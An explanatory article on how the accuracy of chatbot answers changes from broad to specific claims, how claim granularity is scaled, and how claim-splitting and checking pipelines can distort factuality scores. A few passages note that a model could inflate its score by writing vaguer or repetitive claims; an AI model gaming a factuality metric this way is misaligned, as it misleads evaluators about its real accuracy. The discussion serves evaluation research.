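# Accuracy from gist to specific details in AI answers, and whether readers' trust follows it

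## Broad and specific claims in one answer

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that continues a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Chat assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them factual questions, such as who somebody was, what a book argues or when a law took effect. The answer is usually a few paragraphs of fluent prose that mix general statements (she was a pilot) with exact ones (she was born on the 24th of July). Some of these statements are false, and researchers have long counted how many. Two narrower questions are whether a model that gets the gist right also gets the date, the figure and the page number right, and whether people believe the exact parts more than they should because the general parts are correct.

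### One sentence, several claims

A claim is a statement in an answer that can be true or false. Most sentences hold more than one. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give as an example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", which contains a claim about her nationality, another about her profession and a third about her date of birth. Split up in this way, each is an atomic claim, meaning a short, self-contained claim that carries one piece of information. (The splitting goes by the name of claim decomposition and has difficulties of its own.)

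The three claims differ in how many people they fit. Millions of people have been American and a great many have flown aeroplanes, but only a small number were born on that particular day. A broad claim, such as one about a profession, a theme or a century, would be true in many possible states of affairs, while a specific claim would be true in few. Researchers call this difference granularity or level of detail. It is a matter of degree, and there are several scales for it. A specific claim doesn't have to contain a number. Goren and colleagues recount that in February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system, an error of nearly two decades. Without "very first", the claim would be true, because the telescope has photographed such planets.

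Earhart's date of birth can be coarsened step by step:

- born on July 24, 1897
- born in July 1897
- born in 1897
- born in the 1890s
- born in the nineteenth century

A detail ladder is a series of versions of one claim, ordered from specific to general, each implied by the one before it. For a place, the ladder might be Paris, Île-de-France, France, Europe. Goren and colleagues had language models write such ladders, instructing them to generalise one detail at a time and to keep each new version true whenever the previous one was. They checked 582 steps by hand. In 560 of them, the new version was less specific and followed from the old one. Fifteen steps changed some other part of the claim, and seven did not follow at all. Language models can therefore build ladders that are mostly sound, but a large measurement that relies on them will include some faulty steps.

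An answer that says Amelia Earhart was born in "the 1890s" is correct whether the year was 1897 or 1898, while an answer that names the year could be wrong. A reader of This Day in Aviation's *Amelia Mary Earhart (24 July 1897– )* pointed out that the pilot's licence pictured on the page gives her year of birth as 1898. The site's author replied that sources list both years and that he had found no official birth document. He follows a 1997 biography, which gives 1897.

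### What the ladder guarantees

There is one certainty in this subject, and it comes from logic rather than from any experiment. If a fine claim implies a coarser one, the coarser claim is at least as likely to be true:

P(fine) ≤ P(coarse)

The reason is easy to see with the date. Earhart can have been born in 1897 in two ways, on July 24 or on some other day of that year, so

P(born in 1897) = P(born on July 24, 1897) + P(born on another day of 1897)

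and the last term cannot be less than zero. The same argument applies at each rung, and it applies to counts as well as to probabilities. Take a hundred full dates from a model's answers and mark each one three times, for the day, the year and the decade. The number of correct marks can stay level or rise as the marking gets coarser. It cannot fall.

In December 2023, for example, Yona, Aharoni and Geva asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born (*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, 2024). Its replies included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so all three replies gave the right year but the wrong day and month.

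Yona and colleagues also marked answers from PaLM 2-L, a Google model, against lists of acceptable answers that ran from fine to coarse. Of the answers, 49.5% matched the finest entry, 5.6% matched only a coarser one, and 44.9% matched nothing. The share that was right at the fine level but wrong overall was necessarily 0.0%, because the marking accepted a match at any level. This suggests a useful check for anyone who marks the levels separately. If an answer is marked right on the day but wrong on the year, either the list of acceptable answers or the checker is faulty.

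The rule does not determine how much accuracy drops from coarse claims to fine ones. If a model confuses two people of the same name who lived two hundred years apart, it will get the day, year and century all wrong, and the drop is zero. If it has learned roughly when somebody lived and fills in the rest, the drop may be very large. Telling these cases apart requires measurement. Some of the higher accuracy on coarse claims may also be luck, because a century is easier to guess than a day.

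The rule also depends on the specific claim implying the broad one, and negation reverses this. "Earhart was not born in the 1890s" implies "Earhart was not born on July 24, 1897", so the claim about the decade gives more information and is more likely to be false. Someone who sorts claims by whether they contain a full date or a decade will rank these negative claims in the wrong order.

### Where the guarantee stops

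The rule applies only to a claim and coarser versions of it. It doesn't establish that a statement about a book's theme is more likely to be correct than one about its year of publication, because neither implies the other. Most of what readers want to know involves comparisons like this one, and a real answer shows why accuracy has to be measured in these cases.

Goren and colleagues reproduce a biography of the film director George Cukor written by gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. Its general picture is recognisable. Cukor appears as a film director known for his work with actors, whose career ran through the Hollywood studio system. The details are another matter, and they fail at different heights:

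| What the model wrote | What is correct | Where the ladder becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| Born August 4, 1899 | July 7, 1899 | at the year |
| Born in St. Paul, Minnesota | New York City | at the country |
| Died August 11, 1993 | January 24, 1983 | at the century |

Each row necessarily follows the rule. The answer also gives Cukor's age at death as 94, but he was 83. The wrong age matches the two wrong dates, so a reader who checked the passage for consistency would have found no problem.

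Two claims in the same biography come from different ladders. The claim that Cukor started out as a choreographer in a dance troupe is false; he began in the theatre as an assistant stage manager and bit player. The claim that he directed *The Philadelphia Story* in 1940 is true. The false claim is much broader, since thousands of people have been choreographers and only one person directed that film. This is consistent with probability theory. How common such pairs are is an empirical question, and the answer could well differ between dates, places, quotations and themes.

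### Why one score hides the matter

The usual way to grade a long answer is by its factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established the measure by checking short biographies against Wikipedia, and *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for repairing errors in long answers, still uses the same fraction. Goren and colleagues instead report the unsupported share, which they call risk; it is about 70% for the Cukor biography. Whether a claim counts as supported depends on the sources consulted, so a true claim that Wikipedia omits is unsupported if Wikipedia is the only source.

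Counting claims was a clear improvement on marking whole sentences or whole answers right or wrong. A sentence is true only if everything in it is true, and Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported material. Answers have grown longer since. In tests by Goren and colleagues, the average answer from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, contained about 50 atomic claims. Marking an answer that long simply right or wrong would give very little information about its accuracy.

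But the fraction gives every claim the same weight, an assumption that Min and colleagues state openly, and so it cannot show where the errors are. Suppose three answers each contain ten broad claims and ten specific ones:

| | Broad claims correct | Specific claims correct | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 80% |
| Answer B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Answer C | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |

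A reader who copies a date from A will get a wrong one four times in ten, and a reader who copies one from B will get a wrong one twice in ten. Readers can trust C's dates but not its account of what happened.

The mix of broad and specific claims can also change the score, even when accuracy on each kind stays the same. In Answer A, every broad claim is correct and 60% of the specific ones are. At those rates, an answer with 15 broad claims and 5 specific ones gets 18 out of 20 correct, or 90%, while one with 5 broad and 15 specific gets 14 out of 20, or 70%. A model could therefore raise its score by 20 points by writing more vaguely, without becoming more accurate on either kind of claim. Some evaluations guard against very short answers by also measuring recall. In the version *FactCorrector* describes, recall rises with the number of supported claims until that number reaches a chosen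 target. This is of limited help, because "born in the nineteenth century" and "born on July 24, 1897" each count as one supported claim.

The three answers differ in their accuracy profile, the share of claims that are correct at each level of detail. Answer A's profile is 100% at the broad level and 60% at the specific level. With more levels, the profile becomes a curve, and the first thing to find out is what shape that curve has for real models.

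### Answering from memory and from documents

How accuracy changes from broad to specific claims may depend on how the model produced its answer. When a model answers from memory, also called closed-book answering, its only input is the question. It generates the answer from patterns stored in its parameters during training, and it produces a date the same way it produces any other word, as a likely continuation of the text. When a model answers from retrieved documents, a search step first finds relevant pages and adds them to its input. Many assistants now use both methods in one answer.

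Answers drawn from documents still contain wrong details, although details are where documents should help most, because the system can copy an exact date. In the 2023 tests by Min and colleagues, two systems that worked from memory, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, reached a factual precision of 42.5% and 58.3%, while PerplexityAI, which used a search engine, reached 71.5%. These systems are old and differed in more than the search engine, so the gap is only a rough guide to what retrieval adds. The researchers also examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that had been marked as unsupported. In a third of them, a single sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted the claim on a number, a date or a name. For example, PerplexityAI named the right league and the right kind of award for the baseball player Eric Hacker, but called him Pitcher of the Year when Wikipedia lists him as Pitcher of the Week. One therefore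 cannot assume that an accuracy profile measured on answers from memory also holds for answers from documents, or vice versa.

### Belief as a separate quantity

A trust profile, measured separately from accuracy, shows how strongly readers believe claims at each level of detail, for instance as the average probability they give to a broad claim and to a specific one. Suppose that readers of answers like A put 95% on the broad claims and 90% on the specific ones. They are slightly too cautious about the gist and thirty percentage points too confident about the details. If they put 60% on the details instead, the model would be no more accurate, but they would know which parts to look up.

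A steep accuracy profile is therefore not enough to show that anyone is misled; researchers also have to ask readers what they believe. Even the thirty-point gap would not establish a cause, because these readers may believe any date that appears in a tidy sentence, whatever surrounds it. Carry-over is the extra belief a reader gives to a detail because the broad claims around it seemed right, and isolating it takes an experiment. Belief also differs from reliance, which means acting on a claim without checking it. For example, a student may tell a researcher that the date looks doubtful and still copy it into an essay.

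## Putting claims on a scale of detail

To draw an accuracy profile, researchers must first assign each claim a level of detail. This is easy for dates, since a full date is more detailed than its year alone. But answers also contain professions, places, sums of money and themes, which have no natural order. Researchers have built scales in four ways: having language models write coarser versions of a claim, counting the people or things a claim would fit, computing a score from the claim's words, and sorting claims into plain categories such as places and dates. These methods measure somewhat different things, so the profiles they produce may not match.

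### Ladders written by a model

A detail ladder ranks versions of a claim from specific to general without measuring how specific each one is. "Born in Warsaw" ranks as more specific than "born in Poland" because the first implies the second. In Goren and colleagues' prompt, each claim has a subject (Marie Curie) and a fact about her, and the model may change only the fact. At each step, the model makes the smallest generalisation it can and gives its reasons. It stops when another step would make the claim trivial.

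They checked 582 steps by hand, from 150 ladders by five models, and found 96.2% of them sound. The 22 faulty steps can have affected at most 22 ladders, so at least 85% of the ladders were sound from bottom to top. Some faults are easy to overlook. In an answer about the 1967 outbreak of Marburg virus, a case-fatality rate of "at least 20%" became a "double-digit" one, which doesn't follow because a rate of at least 20% could be 100%, a three-digit number.

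The check covered the direction of each step but not its size. On biographies, gpt-oss-120b, a larger version of the model that wrote the Cukor biography, produced 5.7 levels per claim on average, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B produced 3.3. (Each model coarsened its own claims, so the claims may account for some of the difference.) "Two steps up" is therefore not a fixed amount of detail, and researchers who want to give partial credit for coarse answers have to decide what a step is worth. Yona and colleagues use the weight exp(−λ(i − 1)) for level i, counting from the finest. With λ = 0.5, the first three levels earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37; with λ = 1, they earn 1, 0.37 and 0.14. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows only three options, giving 1 for the original claim, 0.6 for one coarser version and 0 for omission. The researchers chose these weights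 rather than measuring them, so it is useful to check how a score based on them would change under different weights.

When a claim contains several details, the prompt by Goren and colleagues has the model generalise the one it is least confident about. This rule suits their purpose of repairing answers, but it needs changing before anyone uses the prompt to measure accuracy. It would remove the least certain details first, so accuracy would probably rise faster from level to level than with a fixed order.

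Ladders can also come from a database. *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses Wikidata, a free collection of facts about people, places and things. Wikidata records that Toronto is in Ontario and Ontario is in Canada, so Ontario is a more specific answer than Canada to the question of where Toronto is. On 400 sampled pairs, human annotators agreed with the database's order 97% of the time, though only 92.5% of the time for occupations. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) avoids these data, partly because they rank Mexico as more specific than Colombia.

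Yona and colleagues combined the two methods by giving a model short Wikidata descriptions to work from. All 358 answers they checked by hand were true, but in 9% of cases the answers were in the wrong order, such as "a public university" before "a public university in Utah". Another 6% were uninformative, such as "a music label" when asked which label represents a singer. None of this is necessary for dates, because a few lines of code can turn a day into a month, a year and a decade.

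### Counting what a claim rules out

No ladder can compare "born in London" with "was a painter", because neither implies the other. Counting can. Take the name out of "Alan Turing was born in London" and a condition remains, being born in London, which some people meet and most do not. Let E be the set of all people and E_c the set of those who meet the condition. Goren and colleagues define the information in the claim as

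I(c) = 1 − log|E_c| / log|E|

where the vertical bars stand for the number of members in a set. The logarithms come from information theory, which measures uncertainty by a quantity known as entropy. If every member of a set is equally likely to be the one in question, the entropy of the set is the logarithm of its size. The fraction is therefore the uncertainty that is left once somebody has heard the claim, as a share of the uncertainty at the start, and I(c) is the share that the claim removes.

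To get the counts, a language model turns each claim into two questions (how many people are there, and how many people were born in London?), and SPINACH, a program that also relies on a language model, translates them into Wikidata queries. Wikidata held 12,352,844 people when Goren and colleagues ran the queries, and listed 20,313 as born in London. With logarithms to base 10,

I(born in London) = 1 − 4.308 / 7.092 ≈ 0.39

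The count for England is 135,340, which gives

I(born in England) = 1 − 5.131 / 7.092 ≈ 0.28

The results are easier to picture as the number of times a group is cut in half. It takes about 23.6 halvings to get from all 12.35 million people to one person. The claim "born in London" narrows the group as much as 9.2 halvings would.

| Condition | People who fit | I(c) | Halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
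| is a person | 12,352,844 | 0 | 0 |
| was born in England | 135,340 | 0.28 | 6.5 |
| was born in London | 20,313 | 0.39 | 9.2 |
| fits one person only | 1 | 1 | 23.6 |

If the counts are correct, the measure never reverses the order of claims on a sound ladder. Everyone born in London was born in England, so "born in London" cannot score lower than "born in England". The measure's main advantage is that it also puts claims from unrelated ladders on one scale.

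The first of the method's assumptions is that every person is equally likely (a uniform prior). Goren and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, but accept it because it lets them work from the sizes of sets alone. However, people who ask a chatbot for biographies do not draw names at random from Wikidata. If most of them ask about American film actors, "was American" gives them much less information than the count implies.

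The ratio also depends on the size of E. If Wikidata listed a thousand times as many people, with the same proportion of Londoners, "born in London" would still narrow the field to one person in 608, but I(c) would fall from 0.39 to 0.28, the current score for England. A similar problem arises when comparing claims about different kinds of things. "Is the capital of France" fits one city and so scores 1, the same as a claim that picks one person out of twelve million. The number of halvings, log₂(|E| / |E_c|), is different for these two claims, which makes it the safer figure for such comparisons.

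A claim that fits nobody has no score, because zero has no logarithm. This is a problem in a study of errors, since a model may credit somebody with a prize or book that doesn't exist. Researchers need a rule for handling these claims before they start counting.

Another problem is that Wikidata leaves out most people who have ever lived and many facts about those it includes. To see how much this matters, Goren and colleagues had an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra estimate the same counts for 500 claims from web searches and general knowledge, without seeing the Wikidata counts. A person did the same for 100 of the claims. About half of the Wikidata scores were within 0.05 of the scores based on these estimates. The average error was 0.135 against the agent and 0.113 against the person, roughly the difference between the scores for London and England, so individual scores can easily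 put two claims in the wrong order. Averages over hundreds of claims are more reliable because the errors largely cancelled out. The mean signed difference was only 0.027 against the agent and 0.005 against the person. However, these averages are reliable only if the gaps in Wikidata do not fall mainly on one kind of claim.

### A score from the words alone

Many statements don't correspond to a set that can be counted, or to one that a database contains. Ellinger and colleagues built Granuscore, which measures a statement's level of detail from its text alone. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the statement is less specific. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing San Diego with California raises the score to 40, and replacing it with the United States raises it to 55.

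The measure uses an embedding, which represents words as points in space whose positions reflect their meaning. The underlying model learned from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific, and it places general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. The space is hyperbolic, so the available room grows very quickly with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with distance from the trunk.

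Distance from the centre is a rough measure of granularity. To refine it, Ellinger and colleagues compare each phrase with 999 fixed reference points drawn at random from Wikidata. A set of decision trees, trained on 6,702 of Yona and colleagues' ladders, combines the distance and the comparisons into one number. Ellinger and colleagues then convert this number into a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns. A sentence's Granuscore is the average over its phrases that refer to something.

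Ellinger and colleagues tested the score on pairs of phrases from ladders held out of training, checking whether it identified the coarser phrase. It ordered 89.03% of pairs correctly within a ladder and 83.76% across unrelated ladders. Counting words did no better than chance. Distance from the centre alone reached 87.86% and 80.82%, so most of the accuracy comes from the embedding, not the later refinements. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that graded each phrase from 1 to 4, reached 81.58% and 76.76%.

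The figure for unrelated ladders is weaker evidence than it looks. To decide whether "skateboarder" is finer than "California", Ellinger and colleagues compared each phrase's position in its own ladder. In any ladder with more than one phrase, the finest was placed at level 1 and the coarsest at level 4, regardless of what they were. But a phrase's position depends on the question. "England" occurs 487 times in the data, 198 times at level 4 and twice at level 1. The test therefore shows how well Granuscore predicts a phrase's usual position in a ladder. It is unknown whether people would put skateboarders and California in the same order, and Ellinger and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no dedicated study of human judgements.

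The training material also has no questions about dates, quantities or page numbers. All its questions ask who, where, which company or which music label. Nobody has shown that the score works for the missing types of detail, which matter a great deal in AI answers.

Granularity also differs from how much a sentence says. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" says more than "The skateboarder won the competition", but it refers to the skateboarder at the same level of granularity. In a technical example from *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias, 2026), replacing "software" with "nginx", a particular web server, makes an instruction both finer and more informative. Adding when or why to restart nginx makes the instruction more informative but no finer.

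In both examples the longer sentence is more specific, because it would be true in fewer situations. Granuscore does not always reflect this. It averages over phrases, so adding a true but general detail can even make a sentence score as coarser. Splitting an answer into atomic claims first would reduce the problem, but Ellinger and colleagues avoid this because splitting can repeat words, such as the name of the subject, and the repeated words then affect the score.

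Specificity and granularity do overlap. Ellinger and colleagues used four sets of sentences that people had rated for specificity. Sentence length alone explained between 24% and 52% of the variation in the ratings, and adding Granuscore raised this by 4 to 12 percentage points. D'Antonio and colleagues found the overlap less dependable in software documentation. When they edited sentences by hand, the average score moved towards finer if they added detail and towards coarser if they removed it. They also had three people rate the specificity of 40 different sentences from each of two sets of documentation. The rank correlation with Granuscore, with its sign reversed so that positive means agreement, was 0.61 for Ansible, a tool for managing servers, but 0.02 for GitHub, a site for sharing code. The raters were not experts and often disagreed with one another. They were also rating specificity,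 so the low figure doesn't prove that Granuscore fails at granularity, but it is a good reason to check the score on any new kind of text before relying on it.

### Plain categories

A much simpler method is to label each claim as a theme, a name, a place, a date, a figure, a reference or a page number, and to report accuracy separately for each label. People can learn the labels in minutes, software finds most dates and names, and readers can see at once what an accuracy score for page numbers measures. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) includes a rubric based on similar categories, in which a language model rates a passage from 0 to 1 according to how many person names, places, organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and durations it contains.

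Such lists work to the extent that exact statements tend to contain the listed items. The false part of Bard's claim about the telescope, "very first", contains none of them. A single label can also cover both broad and specific claims. For example, "in 1897" and "on July 24, 1897" are both dates. The labels also have no common unit, so a list can't be used to determine whether a city is more specific than a surname, or a sum of money more specific than a year. A researcher who arranges the categories from broad to specific is therefore assuming the order, and any slope in the resulting profile depends on that assumption.

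### Which scale for which purpose

| Scale | What it can compare | Unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail ladder | versions of one claim | none, only an order | faulty steps and steps of unequal size |
| I(c), or halvings | any claims with countable sets | share of uncertainty removed, or halvings | gaps in the database |
| Granuscore | phrases and sentences of many kinds | percentile among nouns | untested on dates and figures |
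| Plain categories | claims with the same label | none | fine and coarse claims under one label |

A researcher testing whether accuracy falls as claims become more specific should start with ladders, because the subject and the fact stay the same and only the detail changes. It is also useful to build a separate ladder for each category (day, year and decade for dates; city, region and country for places). The researcher can then see whether dates and places behave alike without deciding which is finer.

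Counting is better for measuring how much an answer says in total, for example to tell whether a model makes fewer errors only because it has become vaguer. Granuscore suits large collections of text about people, places and kinds of things, where nobody has time to build ladders or look up counts. Plain categories are enough for an editor or librarian who only needs to know which parts of an answer to check.

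### A date against its year, and a date against a theme

These scales work worst for comparing the gist of a text with its details, which is probably the comparison readers care about most. They work better when one claim implies the other. For example, if *Moby-Dick* was "published in New York on November 14, 1851", then it was "published in 1851". Both claims concern one event, the same record is enough to check both, and the first is clearly more detailed.

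"The novel is about a captain's hunt for a white whale" has no such relation to the date. By the counting measure, it is more specific than "published in 1851", since many books came out that year and very few are about such a hunt. Rewording the theme as "obsession" makes it broad. The level of a theme depends heavily on its wording, and the count depends on who catalogued the books and how finely. Two careful readers can also disagree about whether a novel is really about obsession, while a publication date can usually be checked against a record.

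Suppose a model gets 95% of themes right but only 70% of dates. The gap might be due to the level of detail, but it might also arise because the checkers marked themes leniently, or because reviews of a book repeat its theme and few give its publication date. A researcher who compares dates with themes has to rule out these other explanations one at a time. Comparing each full date with the year alone removes most of them, because the two claims share a subject, an event and usually a source.

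## Splitting the answer and checking each claim

To draw an accuracy profile, a researcher needs a list of claims with a verdict on each, but a chatbot answers in paragraphs. The usual method, called decompose-then-verify, splits each answer into claims and checks them one by one. Language models do most of the splitting and checking, since people would need months to check thousands of answers with up to fifty claims in each. The method involves many small decisions about what counts as one claim and what counts as correct. Several of these decisions raise the measured accuracy of broad claims, or lower that of specific ones, without any change in the answers.

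### The procedure

Suppose an answer about Amelia Earhart contains the sentence "She was an American aviator born on July 24, 1898", and the correct year is 1897. Checking the sentence takes five steps.

1. Extract the claims. A language model splits the sentence into, say, a nationality, a profession and a date of birth.
2. Make each claim stand alone. "She was an aviator" becomes "Amelia Earhart was an aviator". Researchers call this decontextualisation.
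3. Find evidence. A program searches Wikipedia, the web or some fixed collection for passages about the claim.
4. Label the claim. A person or a second model compares the claim with the passages and chooses a label such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information".
5. Aggregate. The researcher works out the factual precision of the whole answer, or the share of supported claims at each level of detail.

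Early errors carry through to the end. If step 2 replaces "she" with the wrong person, the search returns passages about that person, and even a perfect checker will give the wrong label.

### From FActScore to the current methods

FActScore established this method in 2023. Min and colleagues had a model split each biography into claims, paid freelancers to correct the splits, and paid other freelancers to check each claim against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography. They then built a program to replace the freelancers. For each of the three systems they tested, at least one version of the program came within two percentage points of the human score, but the best version varied by system.

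Biographies are an easy case, because they consist mostly of plain facts and Wikipedia covers many of them. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to LongFact, a set of thousands of questions on 38 topics. Its checker, SAFE, searches Google and judges each claim against the results. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE agreed with paid human annotators 72% of the time, and in a sample of 100 disagreements it was right in 76. SAFE did well against the annotators, but these figures imply that it was wrong on about 7% of all the claims (24% of the 28% in dispute), not counting any that both got wrong.

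SAFE also discards claims that it classifies as irrelevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that critics found this step removes many checkable claims. Those critics built VeriScore (2024), which extracts only claims it classifies as checkable and keeps dates and places attached to them.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) shows how much the choice of splitter matters by running four methods on the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The methods include DnD, which splits a sentence and restores its context in one step, and Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed.

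| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable content captured | Uncheckable content left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

The percentages come from a language model's judgements, which agreed well with hand checks. The inventors of one of the methods ran the comparison. Counting the claims doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and the number of claims varies almost fourfold.

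In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) showed how this affects a score. They had a language model expand 300 replies by doctors to medical questions on Reddit into chatbot-style answers, then split those answers into claims using three methods. One was their own method, also called MedScore, which uses instructions written for medical advice.

| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Supported, GPT-4o judging from memory | Supported by medical literature | Supported by the doctor's reply |
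|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32.0% | 45.3% | 80.9% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70.5% | 63.0% | 93.4% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 81.9% | 65.2% | 94.4% |

So the same answers are 32%, 70% or 82% correct, depending on the method. Much of the difference comes from claims that nobody could check. For example, when a reply began "LOL cute question", FActScore's instructions produced the claim that the question is considered cute. Two annotators went through three answers by hand and accepted only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims as valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39 and 9 of VeriScore's 10.

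Tools that split an answer into claims now seldom misstate it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 extracted claims, in which one misstated the answer and 13 made no sense alone. But a claim can match the answer and still be a poor one to count. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examined how SAFE handled a single answer and found 39 faults against 57 extracted claims, mostly repetitions, vague statements and tautologies.

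They also compared five complete procedures on answers for which people had corrected the claims and the labels. The score combined factual precision with a penalty for supporting too many or too few claims. The human score was 0.792 and FaStfact's was 0.780. The four older procedures, including SAFE and VeriScore, were all too generous, with scores from 0.899 to 0.987. FaStfact's closeness to the human score is harder to judge, because the annotators seem to have worked by editing FaStfact's list of claims, which would pull the human score towards FaStfact's.

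### Two of three, or five of six

The sentence about Earhart shows how the size of the pieces changes a profile. Split into nationality, profession and date of birth, it scores 2 of 3. Another splitter might produce six claims:

- Earhart was a person (true)
- Earhart was American (true)
- Earhart was an aviator (true)
- Earhart was born on the 24th of a month (true)
- Earhart was born in July (true)
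- Earhart was born in 1898 (false)

That makes 5 of 6 claims correct, so the score has risen from 67% to 83% even though the sentence is no better than before. The drop in accuracy from broad to specific claims changes even more, from 100 percentage points to 33. With three claims, both broad ones are correct and the one specific claim is wrong. With six, if day, month and year each count as specific, all three broad claims are correct and so are two of the three specific ones.

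The pieces of a date also differ from the rungs of its ladder. On the ladder, the wrong date becomes true only at "the 1890s". The six-way split gives points for the day and the month as separate claims, which are not on the ladder, and few readers want to know only that somebody was born on the 24th of some month. Under either split, a reader who copies the full date still copies a wrong date.

Broad claims multiply because a specific statement implies so many of them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, give a chain taken from one sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins:

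- He was the command module pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969.
- He was the command module pilot for Apollo 11.
- He was a command module pilot.
- He was a pilot.

If the answer had named the wrong year, three of the four claims would still be true, although the model made only one statement and the splitter produced the easy claims from it. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York can be reduced to "California exists", and *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) quotes the claim "2025 is a date".

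Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose a biography has ten sentences, each with one specific detail, and the splitter extracts "Earhart was an aviator" from each. If six of the details are right, the score is 16 of 20 instead of 6 of 10, and the profile shows ten correct broad claims out of ten, although they are all the same claim. Jiang and colleagues found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily scored above 80% on FActScore-style measures.

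Their remedy, CORE, keeps a set of claims in which none implies another, so the sentence about Collins contributes only its most detailed claim. It weights each claim by −log P, where P is the probability that the claim is true of someone, given only bland facts such as that the person exists. Surprising claims therefore count for more than obvious ones. But CORE can only select from the claims it is given. It would drop "was a person" from the six claims about Earhart, because "was an aviator" implies it, but keep the day, the month and the year, because none of these implies another. The score would still be 4 of 5.

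Keeping details together creates a different problem. If "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" is scored as one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) counts the population, the date and the exclusion as three units, so a wrong year loses only one point of three. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, compared with 0.09 to 0.10 when whole claims were scored. But the human scores come from FActScore's data, in which annotators also counted small pieces, so the closer match is partly because both methods count this way. The units are also not really independent. If 64.5 million was the population in some other year, either the number or the year could be marked wrong.

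### Themes and interpretations

A splitter that looks for checkable claims removes much of what a reader would call the gist. Claimify first deletes uncheckable content, such as the word "iconic" in "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". This is reasonable for fact-checking, because searching can't establish whether a flag is iconic. Human annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences in the Copilot answers.

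Claimify also often drops interpretations because it is unclear whose they are. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence in which John describes the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". Either John or the writer may have drawn that lesson. If the context doesn't show which, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that could be checked. It did so for 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the language model running it.

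A splitter that reads one sentence at a time misses broad claims that no single sentence states. Wan and colleagues give the example of an answer that describes a procedure over several paragraphs. The splitter cannot extract the claim that the procedure has two stages. It also misses the main argument of a book when it is spread over a page of summary.

As a result, the broadest claims in a published profile may include nationalities and professions but hardly any themes. A finding that "broad claims are 95% correct" is then weak evidence that the model understood the book. Methods also differ in how they treat opinion. Of the 30 unsupported claims that Min and colleagues examined, five were subjective, and FActScore had counted them as errors. VeriScore is designed not to extract such claims. Switching from FActScore to VeriScore can therefore raise the measured accuracy of broad claims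 with no change in the model.

### What a claim loses with its context

Cutting a claim out of its sentence can change whether it is true. In an example sentence from Metropolitansky and Larson's paper, John Smith expresses support for government regulations during a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim, "John Smith supports government regulations", seems complete on its own. But a search may show that he opposes healthcare regulation, and the checker will then reject the claim even though the source sentence was correct.

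The error can also go the other way. Splitting may shorten "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" to "Miller has been described as an architect", which a web page about a building architect named Miller would seem to support. In medical advice, splitting often drops a condition. For example, FActScore's instructions produced the claim "The tests are rare" from a sentence that began "If the tests are rare or uncommon".

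Metropolitansky and Larson measured how often missing context changes a claim's verdict. For each claim, they wrote a fuller version that included the missing context, searched for evidence on both versions, and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for up to 13.0% of the other methods' claims.

These disagreements come in two kinds. The fuller version of a claim implies the shorter one, so the shorter one is at least as likely to be true. For 6.5% of Claimify's claims, the short version passes and the full one fails, perhaps because leaving out context made the claim easier to support, as coarsening does. For another 5.0%, the full version passes and the short one fails. These verdicts contradict each other, so there must have been an error in either the search or the check. Some checking errors can therefore be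 detected without knowing the right answers.

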